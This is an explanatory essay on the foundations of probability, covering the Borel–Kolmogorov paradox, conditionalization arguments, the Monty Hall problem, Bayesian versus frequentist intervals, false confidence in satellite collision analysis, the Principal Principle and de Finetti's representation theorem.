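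Suppose you give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that an endless series of tosses contains only heads. If the hypothesis is false, the first tail comes at toss 1, 2, 3, and so on. Under countable additivity, the probabilities of these cases add up to 1/2, so the probability that the first tail is still to come shrinks towards 0 as the heads accumulate. A long enough run of heads therefore brings the probability of the hypothesis as close to 1 as you like. With only finite additivity, you could spread the other 1/2 as in de Finetti's lottery, with probability 0 for a first tail at any particular toss. After a million heads in a row, the hypothesis would then still have probability exactly 1/2.

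The philosopher Kevin Kelly considers this a reason to distrust the theorems. As Weisberg explains it, countable additivity gives probability 0 to the worlds in which the reasoner never reaches the truth, so the reasoner starts out completely biased against failure. The exception for worlds of probability 0 also relies on the reasoner's own probabilities, which may be mistaken. James Hawthorne's convergence theorem does not need countable additivity, but its conclusion is weaker. It concerns how strongly the evidence favours a true hypothesis over a false one, not the probability of the true one.

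A Dutch book with infinitely many bets would also support the rule, but infinite sets of bets produce their own anomalies. Weisberg concludes that the available arguments do not settle the matter. He adds that the bias may be unavoidable, because puzzles about induction suggest that all good inductive reasoning is biased. In the coin example, at least, a reasoner without the bias learns nothing from a million tosses.

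### Conditions with probability zero

Suppose a point falls at random on the surface of the Earth, with equal probabilities for equal areas, and treat the Earth as a perfect sphere. Let λ be the point's longitude and φ its latitude, both in radians. Lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles, in proportion to cos φ, so the joint density is

f(λ, φ) = cos φ / 4π = (1 / 2π) × (cos φ / 2).

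Longitude and latitude are therefore independent. The first has the uniform density 1/2π and the second has the density (cos φ)/2.

If you learn that the point is on the equator, its longitude is still uniformly distributed. If you learn instead that it is on the Greenwich meridian, which runs from pole to pole, its latitude still has the cosine density. The probability that the point is within 30° of the equator is then (sin 30° + sin 30°)/2 = 1/2. A uniform density of 1/π along the meridian would give 1/3, because that stretch is a third of the meridian.

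This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. The equator is a great circle (a circle that divides the sphere in half), and the Greenwich meridian is half of another. Rotating the sphere can move either great circle onto the other without changing any areas, so it is strange that a point is uniformly distributed along one but not the other.

Bertrand asked how likely two random points on a sphere are to be within 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other. Comparing areas gives about 1 in 473,000. But Bertrand also supposed that we know the great circle through both points and divide it into 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes. Two of these arcs touch the first point, which gives 1 in 1,080. Shafer and Vovk report that, according to Borel, the second method wrongly makes probability proportional to length along the circle. A circle without width has probability 0, so Borel considered a thin bundle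 of great circles through the first point. These circles are farthest apart 90° from that point, so the second point is more likely to be there than near the first.

The same reasoning explains the two densities for the Greenwich meridian. A thin strip between two lines of longitude is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so it gives the cosine density. A strip that extends one kilometre on each side of the meridian has almost the same width everywhere, so it gives a nearly uniform density. Both strips shrink to the same half-circle as we make them thinner.

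Kolmogorov concluded that a condition of probability zero, considered in isolation, has no conditional probabilities. On his account, the point's latitude has a distribution on the Greenwich meridian only because that meridian belongs to a family of meridians covering the sphere. The conditional probability of an event A is then a function of longitude. Its average over any range of longitudes, multiplied by the probability of that range, must equal the probability that A occurs and the longitude is in the range. If A is the event that the point lies within 30° of the equator, the constant 1/2 meets this requirement and the constant 1/3 does not, because that band covers half of the Earth's surface.

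Shafer and Vovk's *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) holds that this formal answer cannot completely replace Borel's explanation. It describes a case in which Kolmogorov's definition gives conditional probability zero to the set we conditioned on. The same thing happens with the families in Vitali's argument, whose points lie a rational fraction of a turn apart. Any Borel set made up of whole families has probability 0 or 1, so by Kolmogorov's definition, learning which family contains the spinner's stopping point changes no probabilities. The point is still uniformly distributed over the whole circle, even though we now know it belongs to one infinite list of points with total probability 0.

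The paradox also affects the exchange between sentences and sets because, as *The lion in the attic* (2020) shows, two descriptions of the same event can lead to different densities. Suppose two fair spinners produce numbers X and Y between 0 and 1, and you learn that the numbers are equal. You can describe this as "X − Y is 0" or as "X/Y is 1". Pairs whose difference is close to 0 form a strip of constant width, so X has a uniform density and is below 1/2 with probability 1/2. Pairs whose ratio is close to 1 form a wedge that widens as the numbers grow, so X has density 2x and is below 1/2 with probability 1/4. The two descriptions are true in the same worlds, except the one where both numbers are 0, but neither the sentence nor the set alone determines the answer.

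*A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) argues that the paradox does not arise when you condition on a random variable rather than a bare event. If you learn the value of Y, you can start from small intervals around it, which have positive probability, and shrink them. In practice, the appropriate density also depends on how you learned the information. Measuring longitude to the nearest second supports the cosine density, while a report that the point is within a metre of the meridian supports a nearly uniform one.

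*A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) instead adds a way of measuring distance between outcomes. The distance, the original probabilities and the event together determine a unique conditional probability, even if the event has probability zero. Rotations that preserve both distances and probabilities cannot affect the result, so with ordinary distance on a sphere, all great circles are treated the same way. But someone still has to choose the distance, and the paper notes that researchers who analyse ancient magnetic fields disagree about which to use.

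### Starting from conditional probability

Hájek asks how likely a random point on the Earth is to be in the Western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator. The answer seems to be 1/2, but the usual formula, P(A ∩ B)/P(B), gives 0/0. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi avoided this problem by making conditional probability the basic notion. *The axiomatic melting pot. Teaching probability theory in Prague during the 1930's* describes an earlier theory of the same kind by Pankraz. Weisberg gives these axioms in the spirit of Popper and Rényi:

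1. For every non-empty event C, the function P(·|C) obeys the ordinary probability rules.
2. P(C|C) = 1.
3. P(A ∩ B|C) = P(A|B ∩ C) × P(B|C).

The unconditional probability of A is P(A|Ω). If C is Ω, the third axiom becomes P(A ∩ B) = P(A|B) × P(B), so the usual formula is a theorem whenever P(B) is positive. When P(B) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever the value of P(A|B), so P(A|B) can be 1/2, as Hájek's example seems to require.

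This freedom does not remove the difficulty on the sphere. The axioms allow a uniform density on every meridian, which treats all great circles alike. The probability of being within 30° of the equator would then be 1/2 before you learn the longitude and 1/3 after, whatever the longitude is. As with the two lotteries, you would know in advance how your opinion would change. Anyone who uses these axioms must give up either the equal treatment of great circles or the principle that an overall probability is an average of conditional ones.

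Weisberg also doubts whether a degree of confidence can be a basic attitude to two propositions at once, in the way that belief is an attitude to one. Another option is to give the equator an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. Brian Skyrms showed that such probabilities can produce the answer 1/2 in Hájek's example. Hájek objects that the standard proofs that infinitesimals exist do not let anyone pick out a particular one, so nobody can say which is the equator's probability.

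### "All" and "some"

Propositional logic treats "every swan is white" as a single unit, with no connection to "the first swan is white". Predicate logic represents objects, their properties and relations, and quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Carnap had assigned probabilities to quantifier-free sentences about a list of named individuals. Haim Gaifman extended this to full predicate logic in 1964, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss developed it further.

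As *Countable infinitary theories admitting an invariant measure* (2017) explains, Gaifman gave coherence conditions for formulas about a fixed domain of objects. If c₁, c₂, c₃, … are names for all the objects, the condition for quantifiers is that

P(some object is F) = the limit of P(c₁ is F or … or cₙ is F) as n grows,

P(every object is F) = the limit of P(c₁ is F and … and cₙ is F) as n grows.

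The set of worlds where some swan is black is the union of the sets where the first swan is black, where the second swan is black, and so on. Gaifman's condition then follows from countable additivity, and Gaifman and Snir note that their probabilities for sentences can also be treated as measures on sets of worlds. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, maintain that a fixed domain of named objects and the finite rules imply the condition. De Finetti's lottery is a counterexample. In it, "some ticket wins" has probability 1, but "ticket 1 or … or ticket n wins" has probability 0 for every n. All the finite rules hold, so the condition needs an assumption about infinite lists as well as a fixed domain.

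Scott and Krauss used a language that allows infinitely long "or" sentences, so they could state countable additivity directly for sentences. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, describes how this work gave probability its own versions of logical consistency and consequence, and proposes extending them beyond formal languages. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) extends Gaifman's condition to higher-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties and functions.

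The condition shows when observations can support a general law. Suppose you consider every proportion of white swans equally likely. The probability that the first n swans are all white is then 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0, so "every swan is white" has probability 0 and no number of white swans can raise it. If you instead give the law itself probability 1/2 and spread the other 1/2 over the proportions as before, the probability that the first n are white is

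1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1),

which approaches 1/2. After n white swans, the law has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.99 when n = 100.

Gaifman and Snir call giving probability 0 to a sentence that could be true a kind of dogmatism, since no evidence can change that probability. They prove that reducing this dogmatism requires probability functions that are harder to define. Arithmetic is an extreme case, because Mercier and colleagues prove that any probability function that gives probability 1 to the standard axioms and satisfies Gaifman's condition must give 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood.

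### Does probability theory extend logic?

Jaynes described probability theory as an extension of logic. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on the website Meaningness, David Chapman replies that probability theory extends only propositional logic, the subject of Cox's theorem. Propositional logic cannot show that "Socrates is mortal" follows from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", because it treats the three statements as unrelated units.

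Chapman argues that people often overlook this limit because they interpret formulas intelligently. "P(boojum|snark) = 0.4" is supposed to mean that a snark has probability 0.4 of being a boojum, but nothing in the formula indicates that both words refer to the same creature. In "P(grue|cave) = 0.7", they refer to different things, a monster and the cave where you might meet it. Predicate logic uses variables to make such relationships explicit. Chapman concludes that people mistakenly credit probability theory with this ability to express relationships, which comes from predicate logic.

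Chapman also claims that probability theory cannot be used to reason from particular facts to general ones. In one example, DNA tests give probability 0.99 that Arthur is Edward's father, 0.99 that Harold is, and 0.01 that Arthur and Harold are the same person. These results should reduce our confidence that every vertebrate has exactly one father, but Chapman holds that the calculation is outside the scope of probability theory.

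The ordinary rules do give an answer, at least if all three probabilities rest on the same evidence. Arthur and Harold are two different fathers of Edward unless Arthur is not his father, Harold is not his father, or Arthur and Harold are the same individual. Each of these exceptions has probability 0.01, so the probability that Edward has both fathers is at least 0.97. If Edward is certainly a vertebrate, the probability of "every vertebrate has exactly one father" is then at most 0.03. Predicate logic is needed to show that Edward having two fathers would contradict the general claim, but the other steps need only arithmetic.

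Blais's *Probability Does Extend Logic* responds similarly, treating "every vertebrate has only one father" and "every vertebrate has one or two fathers" as models to compare using the data. Blais adds that Jaynes made every probability conditional on background information, which can specify which creature or cave a formula is about. This answers the complaint about ambiguity, but it also means accepting that the formula alone does not represent the relationships.

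Van Horn announced his theorem in an online post, *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, and one participant in the discussion suggested that probabilities over possible worlds are enough. Suppose there are ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible worlds, and every raven is black in 1,024 of them. Even a sentence with one quantifier inside another, such as "every raven has the same colour as some crow", corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. If all worlds are equally likely, that sentence has probability 1,046,530/1,048,576, or about 0.998.

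Others objected that this method works only for small, restricted problems, and that nobody who applies statistics starts with probabilities for complete states of the world. Those who make the first objection overlook Gaifman's work on infinite domains. The second is about what people can do in practice, and also applies to large problems in propositional logic, since forty basic sentences generate more than a trillion worlds. Van Horn agrees that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and considers predicate logic a tool for building the models to which people then apply probability.

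Chapman's most difficult example has one probability inside another. It is hard to say what it would mean to give probability 0.8 to the statement "for every x, the probability that x is a boojum, given that x is a snark, is 0.4". Gaifman's theory assigns probabilities to sentences about objects, but those sentences do not themselves mention probabilities. Chapman reports that researchers have developed only restricted logics for such mixtures, and that a general theory is out of reach.

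Many of these statements make sense if the two numbers describe different things. The inner number can be a physical chance or a long-run rate, and the outer one a degree of confidence about it. Suppose you have confidence 1/2 that 40% of snarks are boojums and confidence 1/2 that 70% are, and a randomly chosen snark turns out to be a boojum. Bayes' rule lowers your confidence in the 40% rate to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or about 0.36. Chapman asks whether the statement that the rate is 40% is false if the true figure is 0.400001. It is false if taken literally, so statisticians usually give probabilities to ranges of rates instead of exact values.

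## Learning from evidence under each interpretation

In the factory example, an inspector can know that a faulty item has probability 0.6 of coming from the third machine, while giving probability 1/2 that the untested item on the bench came from that machine. If a test then shows that this item is faulty, the two interpretations differ in how they describe what happens.

In terms of sets, the inspector discards the outcomes in which the item is sound and rescales the rest. If the probabilities are frequencies, none of them has changed. The third machine still makes half of all items and 60% of the faulty ones, and the inspector has only moved from the first class to the second. In terms of confidence, an opinion has changed. The inspector was 0.5 confident that the item came from the third machine and now needs a new number, which should be the earlier conditional probability:

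P_new(H) = P_old(H|E).

Philosophers call this rule conditionalization. It is what people usually mean by updating with Bayes' rule, although Bayes' rule is a theorem about probabilities held at one time. The probability rules do not imply conditionalization, so it needs a separate argument. An inspector who jumped from 0.5 to 0.9 could be coherent both before and after the test.

### Why plan to conditionalize?

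David Lewis devised the best-known argument, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose an examiner is waiting for an ink test on a letter. The examiner is 0.5 confident that the test will find ink from the right period, and 0.6 confident that the letter is genuine if it does. But the examiner plans to be only 0.5 confident that the letter is genuine after the test finds period ink. An opponent who knows this plan sells the examiner three tickets, each at the price the examiner considers fair.

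| The ticket pays | Price |
|---|---|
| 1 euro if the ink is period ink and the letter is genuine | 0.30 |
| 0.60 euros if the ink is not period ink | 0.30 |
| 0.10 euros if the ink is period ink | 0.05 |

The tickets cost 0.65 euros. If the ink is wrong, the examiner gets back 0.60. If it is right, the third ticket pays 0.10 and the first becomes a ticket on "genuine", which the examiner will sell for 0.50. The total is again 0.60, so the examiner loses 0.05 either way. In general, the loss is P(E) times the gap between P(H|E) and the planned number. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar case with a guaranteed loss of two cents, and calls the wagers a diachronic Dutch book because the last one has to come later than the others.

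Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue from accuracy instead of money. The examiner's present probability for "genuine", given that the ink is right, is 0.6. Under the Brier score, or any other strictly proper score, 0.6 is also the later confidence with the lowest expected penalty if the ink is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* gives the general proof. But the examiner calculates the expectation from present opinions, so somebody with absurd opinions will also expect to do best by conditionalizing on them. *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* points out that the usual accuracy argument for coherence is stronger, because it shows that incoherent opinions have an alternative that is more accurate whatever happens. The paper offers an argument of this stronger kind for conditionalization too.

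The standard objection to the betting argument is that a similar argument supports Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which can require unreasonable confidence. Under this principle, anyone who expects to be 0.9 confident of something tomorrow should be 0.9 confident of it now. Suppose you are 0.2 confident this afternoon that you could drive home safely after a party, but you know that several drinks will make you 0.9 confident. An opponent can buy a ticket on your safe driving from you now for 0.20 and sell it back to you tonight for 0.90. You are certain to lose 0.70, but it would be foolish to avoid the loss by becoming more confident now.

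Rachael Briggs proposed a "suppositional test" to reject the argument for Reflection while keeping Lewis's. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* replies that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. A simpler defence of the distinction is that the examiner chose a plan, whereas the drinker only predicts a lapse. The examiner endorses every part of the losing combination today and could avoid the loss by planning to move to 0.6. The drinker already regards tonight's confidence as a mistake. On this defence, the betting argument concerns how people should plan to respond to evidence and does not show that every change of opinion that could lose money is irrational.

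### The Monty Hall problem

Conditionalizing on E gives the wrong answer if E leaves out something relevant that you learned. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. You choose door 1, and the host opens door 3, showing that the prize is not there. You must then decide whether to switch to door 2.

The answer depends on how the host chose the door. One host knows where the prize is and always opens an unchosen door without it, tossing a coin if both unchosen doors are empty. Another doesn't know where the prize is and tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3. The table shows in how many of 600 typical games the host opens door 3.

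| Prize behind | Host who knows | Host who opens at random |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Door 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 100 (the prize appears) |

If the host knows where the prize is, it is behind door 2 in 200 of the 300 games, so switching wins with probability 2/3. If the host opens a door at random, seeing that door 3 is empty rules out the last row, and switching wins in 100 of the remaining 200 games, or with probability 1/2. You see an empty door 3 in both cases, but the two hosts had different chances of showing it to you.

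The probability also depends on the coin toss. If the knowing host instead opened door 3 whenever the rules allowed it, door 3 would open in all 200 games with the prize behind door 1, and the probability would be 1/2. If the host opened door 2 whenever the rules allowed it, an open door 3 would prove that the prize was behind door 2.

The usual mistake in the Monty Hall problem is to conditionalize on "the prize is not behind door 3", which gives each remaining door a probability of 1/2 however the host chooses which door to open. Gallow explains in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that the betting theorems for conditionalization assume that the things you might learn are mutually exclusive. "The host opened door 2" and "the host opened door 3" are mutually exclusive, but "the prize is not behind door 2" and "the prize is not behind door 3" are both true when the prize is behind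 door 1.

Someone who makes this mistake with a knowing host can lose money every time. Before the host acts, they would sell a ticket that pays one euro if the prize is behind door 1 for 1/3 of a euro. Whichever door the host opens, they would then buy the ticket back for 1/2 of a euro, losing 1/6 of a euro.

### One unknown constant

The two interpretations give the same answer to the Monty Hall problem because the prize's position varies from game to game. They can differ over a constant of nature, which has only one value. Frequentist statisticians, who interpret probabilities as frequencies, assign them to the data that an experiment might produce but not to the constant. Bayesian statisticians interpret probabilities as degrees of confidence and assign them to both.

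Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, give a very small example. Two independent observations, X₁ and X₂, each equal θ + 1 or θ − 1 with probability 1/2, where θ is an unknown constant. The procedure is to estimate θ by the average of the observations if they differ, and by X₁ − 1 if they are equal. If θ is in fact 7, there are four equally likely results:

| X₁ | X₂ | Estimate | Correct? |
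|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 7 | yes |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | yes |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | yes |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | no |

The same pattern holds for every θ, so the procedure is right in 75% of repetitions. But if the observations are 6 and 8, θ must be 7, and it would be odd to report only 75% confidence in that answer. If both are 8, θ could be 7 or 9, and each would have produced this result with probability 1/4. Someone who considered 7 and 9 equally likely beforehand, as with a flat prior that treats all values of θ alike, should now give each a probability of 1/2.

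A 75% confidence interval comes from a procedure that covers the true value in at least 75% of repetitions, whatever that value is. A 75% credible interval is a range with 75% posterior probability. In the example, where the intervals are single points, "7, with 75% confidence" is a correct statement about the procedure even when the observations are 6 and 8, but it is a poor guide to how confident one should be in 7. *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) makes the general point that before seeing a frequentist claim, you should believe it will be right with the stated probability, but once you see it, your confidence may reasonably differ.

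Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, calls the example rigged because the range of possible data depends on θ, a case many standard theorems exclude, and because the estimate does not come from any optimal method. He also objects that the 75% relies on illegitimate probabilities for θ. That objection is mistaken, because the table fixes θ and counts possible data. His other objections are stronger, since few real experiments can reveal a constant exactly.

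The problem also arises with ordinary measurements. Suppose two measurements have independent normal errors of the same unknown size. The range between them is a 50% confidence interval for the true value. Let m be their midpoint and h half the distance between them. Berger and Wolpert cite Lawrence Brown's 1967 result that the interval covers the true value at least two thirds of the time among repetitions where |m| is less than about 2.4h, whatever the true value and the size of the errors. A known feature of the data can therefore show that the stated 50% is too low.

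Frequentists can reply by conditioning on such features. In the example with θ, the observations differ in half of all repetitions, whatever θ is. Whether they differ is therefore an ancillary statistic, which is a feature whose distribution does not depend on the unknown constant. The procedure is right in every repetition where the observations differ and in half of those where they are equal. These are ordinary frequencies and need no prior. Berger (2024), in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, accepts that the 100% and 50% reports have "a fully frequentist justification".

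He compares the example to one from the statistician David Cox. Each day, an employee randomly receives an instrument with variance 1 or one with variance 3, and knows which it is. The average variance is 2, but that describes neither instrument.

It is not always clear what to condition on. Berger recounts an example by Debabrata Basu in which each data point is a pair of numbers and the unknown is the correlation between the two. Neither the first numbers alone nor the second numbers alone provide information about the correlation, but conditioning on the first leads to a different estimate than conditioning on the second. Brown's result presents a similar difficulty. It compares the midpoint with zero, but any other number chosen in advance would work as well, and each choice selects different repetitions. Berger and Wolpert therefore do not treat every such subset as a defect, and they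 consider the usual interval reasonable in Brown's case.

Some problems have no suitable ancillary statistic. In one example, θ lies between 0 and 1, and an instrument reports it exactly with probability 1 − θ and otherwise reads 0. A positive reading is certainly correct, but how often positive readings occur depends on θ. A Bayesian avoids choosing what to condition on by conditioning on all the data, but needs a prior.

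### When the prior or the model is wrong

Suppose a Bayesian gives probability 0.9 to θ = 7 and 0.1 to θ = 9, and both observations are 8. These observations are equally probable under the two values, so the posterior for 7 is still 0.9. If 90% of the instruments a factory makes have θ = 7, concluding that θ = 7 will be right 90% of the time. But if the 0.9 was only an opinion and θ is 9, the same conclusion will be wrong every time this pair of observations recurs.

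Coherence does not protect against this, and a correct prior protects against it only on average. Even in the factory, the 90% report is always wrong for instruments with θ = 9. *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) makes the same general point, that credible regions with a correct prior guarantee the stated coverage on average over the possible values of θ. A confidence procedure has to guarantee it for each value.

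In the position paper *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) apply this criticism to machine learning. They note that Bayes' rule solves an optimization problem by finding the distribution that best balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior. Solving that problem doesn't guarantee how often the resulting intervals will contain the truth, so they propose treating a posterior as a weighted collection of models until someone has checked its intervals.

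One simulation study tested 90% prediction intervals in a regression with 20 coefficients and only 30 observations. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The study compared 21 priors for the coefficients, each with variance 2, centred on the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The intervals covered less than 90% of new observations under every prior, and only about 50% under the most extreme priors. Adjusting the intervals' width using another 30 observations raised coverage to 90% for priors centred between −5 and 5.

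The extreme priors show how much damage a bad prior can do when data are scarce, but they were expected to fail because they were about seven standard deviations from the average true coefficient. The prior centred on 0 was wider than the distribution of the true coefficients, so exact Bayesian intervals would contain the true values at least 90% of the time on average over many runs. Any shortfall with that prior therefore needs another explanation, such as the study's use of numerical approximations or its averaging over only ten runs.

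Bayes' rule solves an optimization problem, but the same calculation is still conditionalization, so a posterior may still express uncertainty. The objection to reading it that way is stronger for large neural networks, where hardly anyone has real opinions about the individual parameters and there are too few data to make the choice of prior unimportant.

Frequentist guarantees also depend on assumptions. When Melev and Kauermann left an important variable out of the model, even the adjusted intervals missed their target, a failure they attribute mainly to numerical limits. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, recommend adjusting Bayesian intervals to have the stated coverage for every parameter value. This removes the dependence on the prior, but their proof still assumes the model of the data is correct.

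### False confidence

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, found a case in which worse data make a collision look less likely. Operators estimate how far apart two satellites will be at their closest approach, and a collision occurs if the distance is less than R, the sum of their radii. The usual calculation puts a normal distribution around the estimate, as a flat prior would. If the distribution has standard deviation S in each direction, the probability of a collision is highest when the estimate is a direct hit, and even then it is only

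1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

When S is ten times R, this is about 0.005. The operator will therefore be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the tracking data show, even if a collision is about to happen. Balch and colleagues report that uncertainties this large are typical.

Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. A NASA group treated any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. When S is ten times R, this threshold detects 91% of head-on collisions, and when S is twenty times R, it detects 65%. When S exceeds about 34 times R, it detects none.

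Balch and colleagues trace this to a general theorem about posteriors with a bounded density. For any true value of θ and any level of confidence below 100%, some false proposition will receive at least that much confidence in as large a share of repetitions as you like, short of all of them. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a height that the posterior density rarely exceeds.
2. Draw a region around the true θ so small that, at this height, its total probability is at most 1%.
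3. The proposition "θ lies outside this region" is false, but it almost always receives a probability of at least 99%.

They conclude that on this question "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong".

A Bayesian can accept the theorem and reject that conclusion. Suppose a rod is exactly 10 centimetres long and you measure it with an ordinary ruler. It is reasonable to be very confident that its length is not within a thousandth of a millimetre of 10 centimetres. That claim is false, but it is reasonable to be equally confident about thousands of other tiny ranges, and you will be right about all but one or two of them. The theorem identifies the one false claim by using the true length, which you do not know.

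Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, replies that false confidence also affects claims people care about. He simulated regressions with true intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1, so the line crosses zero at −3. With 25 observations and a standard default prior, the posterior often gave a high probability to the false claim that the line crosses zero above −1. But the original theorem shows only that such claims exist, and Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, describes only some of them. He conjectures that false confidence tends to arise with nonlinear functions of the parameters, such as a ratio or the distance between two satellites.

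In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) offer a frequentist alternative for the satellites. A confidence distribution looks like a posterior, but the intervals read from it have the stated coverage. In one of their examples, a collision means a distance below 2, the observed distance is 5 and the standard error in each direction is 2.5. They assign 0.222 confidence to a collision, because satellites exactly 2 apart would produce an observed distance of at least 5 with that probability. The flat-prior posterior probability of a collision is just under 0.05. In simulations with a true distance of 1.99, their method assigned more than 95% confidence to safety in only about 5% of cases, while the Bayesian probability of safety rose as the data got worse.

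Balch and colleagues prefer to drop the addition rule, as belief functions do, so that poor data can leave both "collision" and "no collision" with little support. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) argues that frequentist calibration for every possible claim requires giving up additive probabilities. Such calibration is not enough by itself, though. Martin notes that a method that never gives positive support to any uncertain claim is safe from false confidence but useless for learning.

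The main Bayesian answer is that a false-confidence rate is calculated by holding the true θ fixed and varying the data, whereas the operator knows the data but not θ. Suppose the satellites' relative positions are spread as evenly as the flat prior implies. Then of 1,000 encounters with a predicted direct hit and S at ten times R, about five will end in a collision, so 99.5% is the right confidence in safety. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), which criticizes default priors, grants that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as an extreme case of a wrong prior, in which the parameter has one fixed value and the prior spreads probability over many.

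This answer is convincing when records of past encounters support the prior, but much less so when an operator chose a flat prior for convenience. Even with a sound prior, an operator who is 99.5% confident of safety should still move the satellite if a collision would cost more than 200 times as much as a manoeuvre that avoids it.

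## From frequencies to confidence in a single claim

A satellite operator with good records knows how often past encounters ended in a collision, but must decide about the next one. The rules of probability alone do not turn a frequency among many cases into confidence about one of them. Halpern's 1990 paper *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* illustrates the difference with two statements. The first is that a randomly chosen bird flies with probability above 0.9, and the second is that Tweety, a particular bird, flies with probability above 0.9.

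### Two logics for two statements

Halpern's first logic puts a probability measure on the domain, which is the set of individuals under discussion. If the domain is ten equally weighted birds and nine of them fly, a randomly chosen bird flies with probability 0.9. The second logic puts a measure on possible worlds, so the probability that Tweety flies is the total weight of the worlds in which he does.

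Neither logic can replace the other. In the first, "Tweety flies" is either true or false, whichever individual we draw from the domain, so its probability is 1 or 0. In the second, "for every bird x, the probability that x flies is 0.9" describes the reasoner's confidence about each bird, not the proportion of birds that fly. It becomes false when the reasoner learns that one of the birds is a penguin, even though nine birds in ten still fly.

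Halpern also combined the logics, with one measure on individuals and another on worlds. The combination shows why the first statement does not entail the second. Suppose that every world has the same ten birds, and that all of them fly except Tweety. A randomly chosen bird then flies with probability 0.9, but Tweety flies with probability 0. The combined logic can also express a confidence of 0.8 that at least 90% of birds fly, which is close to the nested probabilities Chapman asked for.

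First-order logics of probability are so expressive that no complete set of axioms for them is possible in general, as Halpern showed. Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026) prove in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* that the known lower bounds on the logics' complexity still hold for small fragments without addition or multiplication.

### Matching confidence to known chances

To get from the general statement to Tweety, we need a further principle. The best known is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which tells people to match their confidence to any chance they know. In the simplified form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is

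C(A | ch(A) = x) = x,

where ch(A) is the chance of A and C is a rational person's confidence at the beginning of enquiry. If you know that a coin has chance 0.8 of landing heads, you should be 0.8 confident of heads. If you are equally confident that the chance is 0.5 and that it is 0.8, you should average the two and be 0.65 confident.

The principle has to exclude some evidence. Someone who has seen a fair coin land heads should be certain that it did, although the chance of heads was 1/2. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible, because it bears on the result without bearing on its chance.

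A similar principle uses relative frequency instead of chance, and would take us from "90% of birds fly" to a confidence of 0.9 that Tweety flies. It needs a similar exception, because learning that Tweety is a penguin should change our confidence that Tweety flies, even though the frequency among birds stays the same.

Neither principle follows from the probability rules, so a defender of either has to argue that rationality requires more than coherence. The Principal Principle also doesn't help with a document that may be forged, because on Lewis's theory the chance that it is genuine is already 0 or 1.

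### When the order of results does not matter

Bruno de Finetti did not believe in objective chances, but he explained why people reason as if there were some. His explanation starts from exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the results makes no difference to their joint probability. For three tosses of a coin, someone with exchangeable opinions gives the same probability to (heads, heads, tails), (heads, tails, heads) and (tails, heads, heads). Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If you don't know a coin's bias, your opinions about its tosses can be exchangeable even though each head makes you more confident of another.

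De Finetti proved his representation theorem in the 1930s. Suppose your opinions about an endless series of successes and failures are exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every particular sequence of n results with k successes, your probability is

∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(p).

If the trials were independent and each had chance p of success, the sequence would have probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The integral averages this over the possible values of p, so you reason exactly as if the trials had a fixed but unknown chance of success and F were your opinion about that chance. By the law of large numbers, p is also the long-run frequency of success. Given that the long-run frequency is x, your confidence in a success on the next trial is therefore x. For exchangeable opinions, we can prove that confidence matches frequency without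 assuming it as a separate principle.

To get a number from the theorem, we have to choose F. Laplace's choice amounts to a flat distribution. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the probability of success on the next trial is then

∫ p⁹(1 − p)² dp / ∫ p⁸(1 − p)² dp = (1/660) / (1/495) = 9/12.

In general, k successes in n trials give (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The result of 0.75 is a little closer to 1/2 than the observed frequency of 0.8.

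Other choices of F give other numbers. Rudolf Carnap proposed a family of rules which, for two kinds of result, has the form

(k + λ/2) / (n + λ).

Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting λ = 20 corresponds to a prior opinion concentrated around 1/2, and the same 8 successes in 10 then give only 18/30, or 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics object that any setting of λ is arbitrary. The choice matters less as the data grow. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the two settings give about 0.799 and 0.794.

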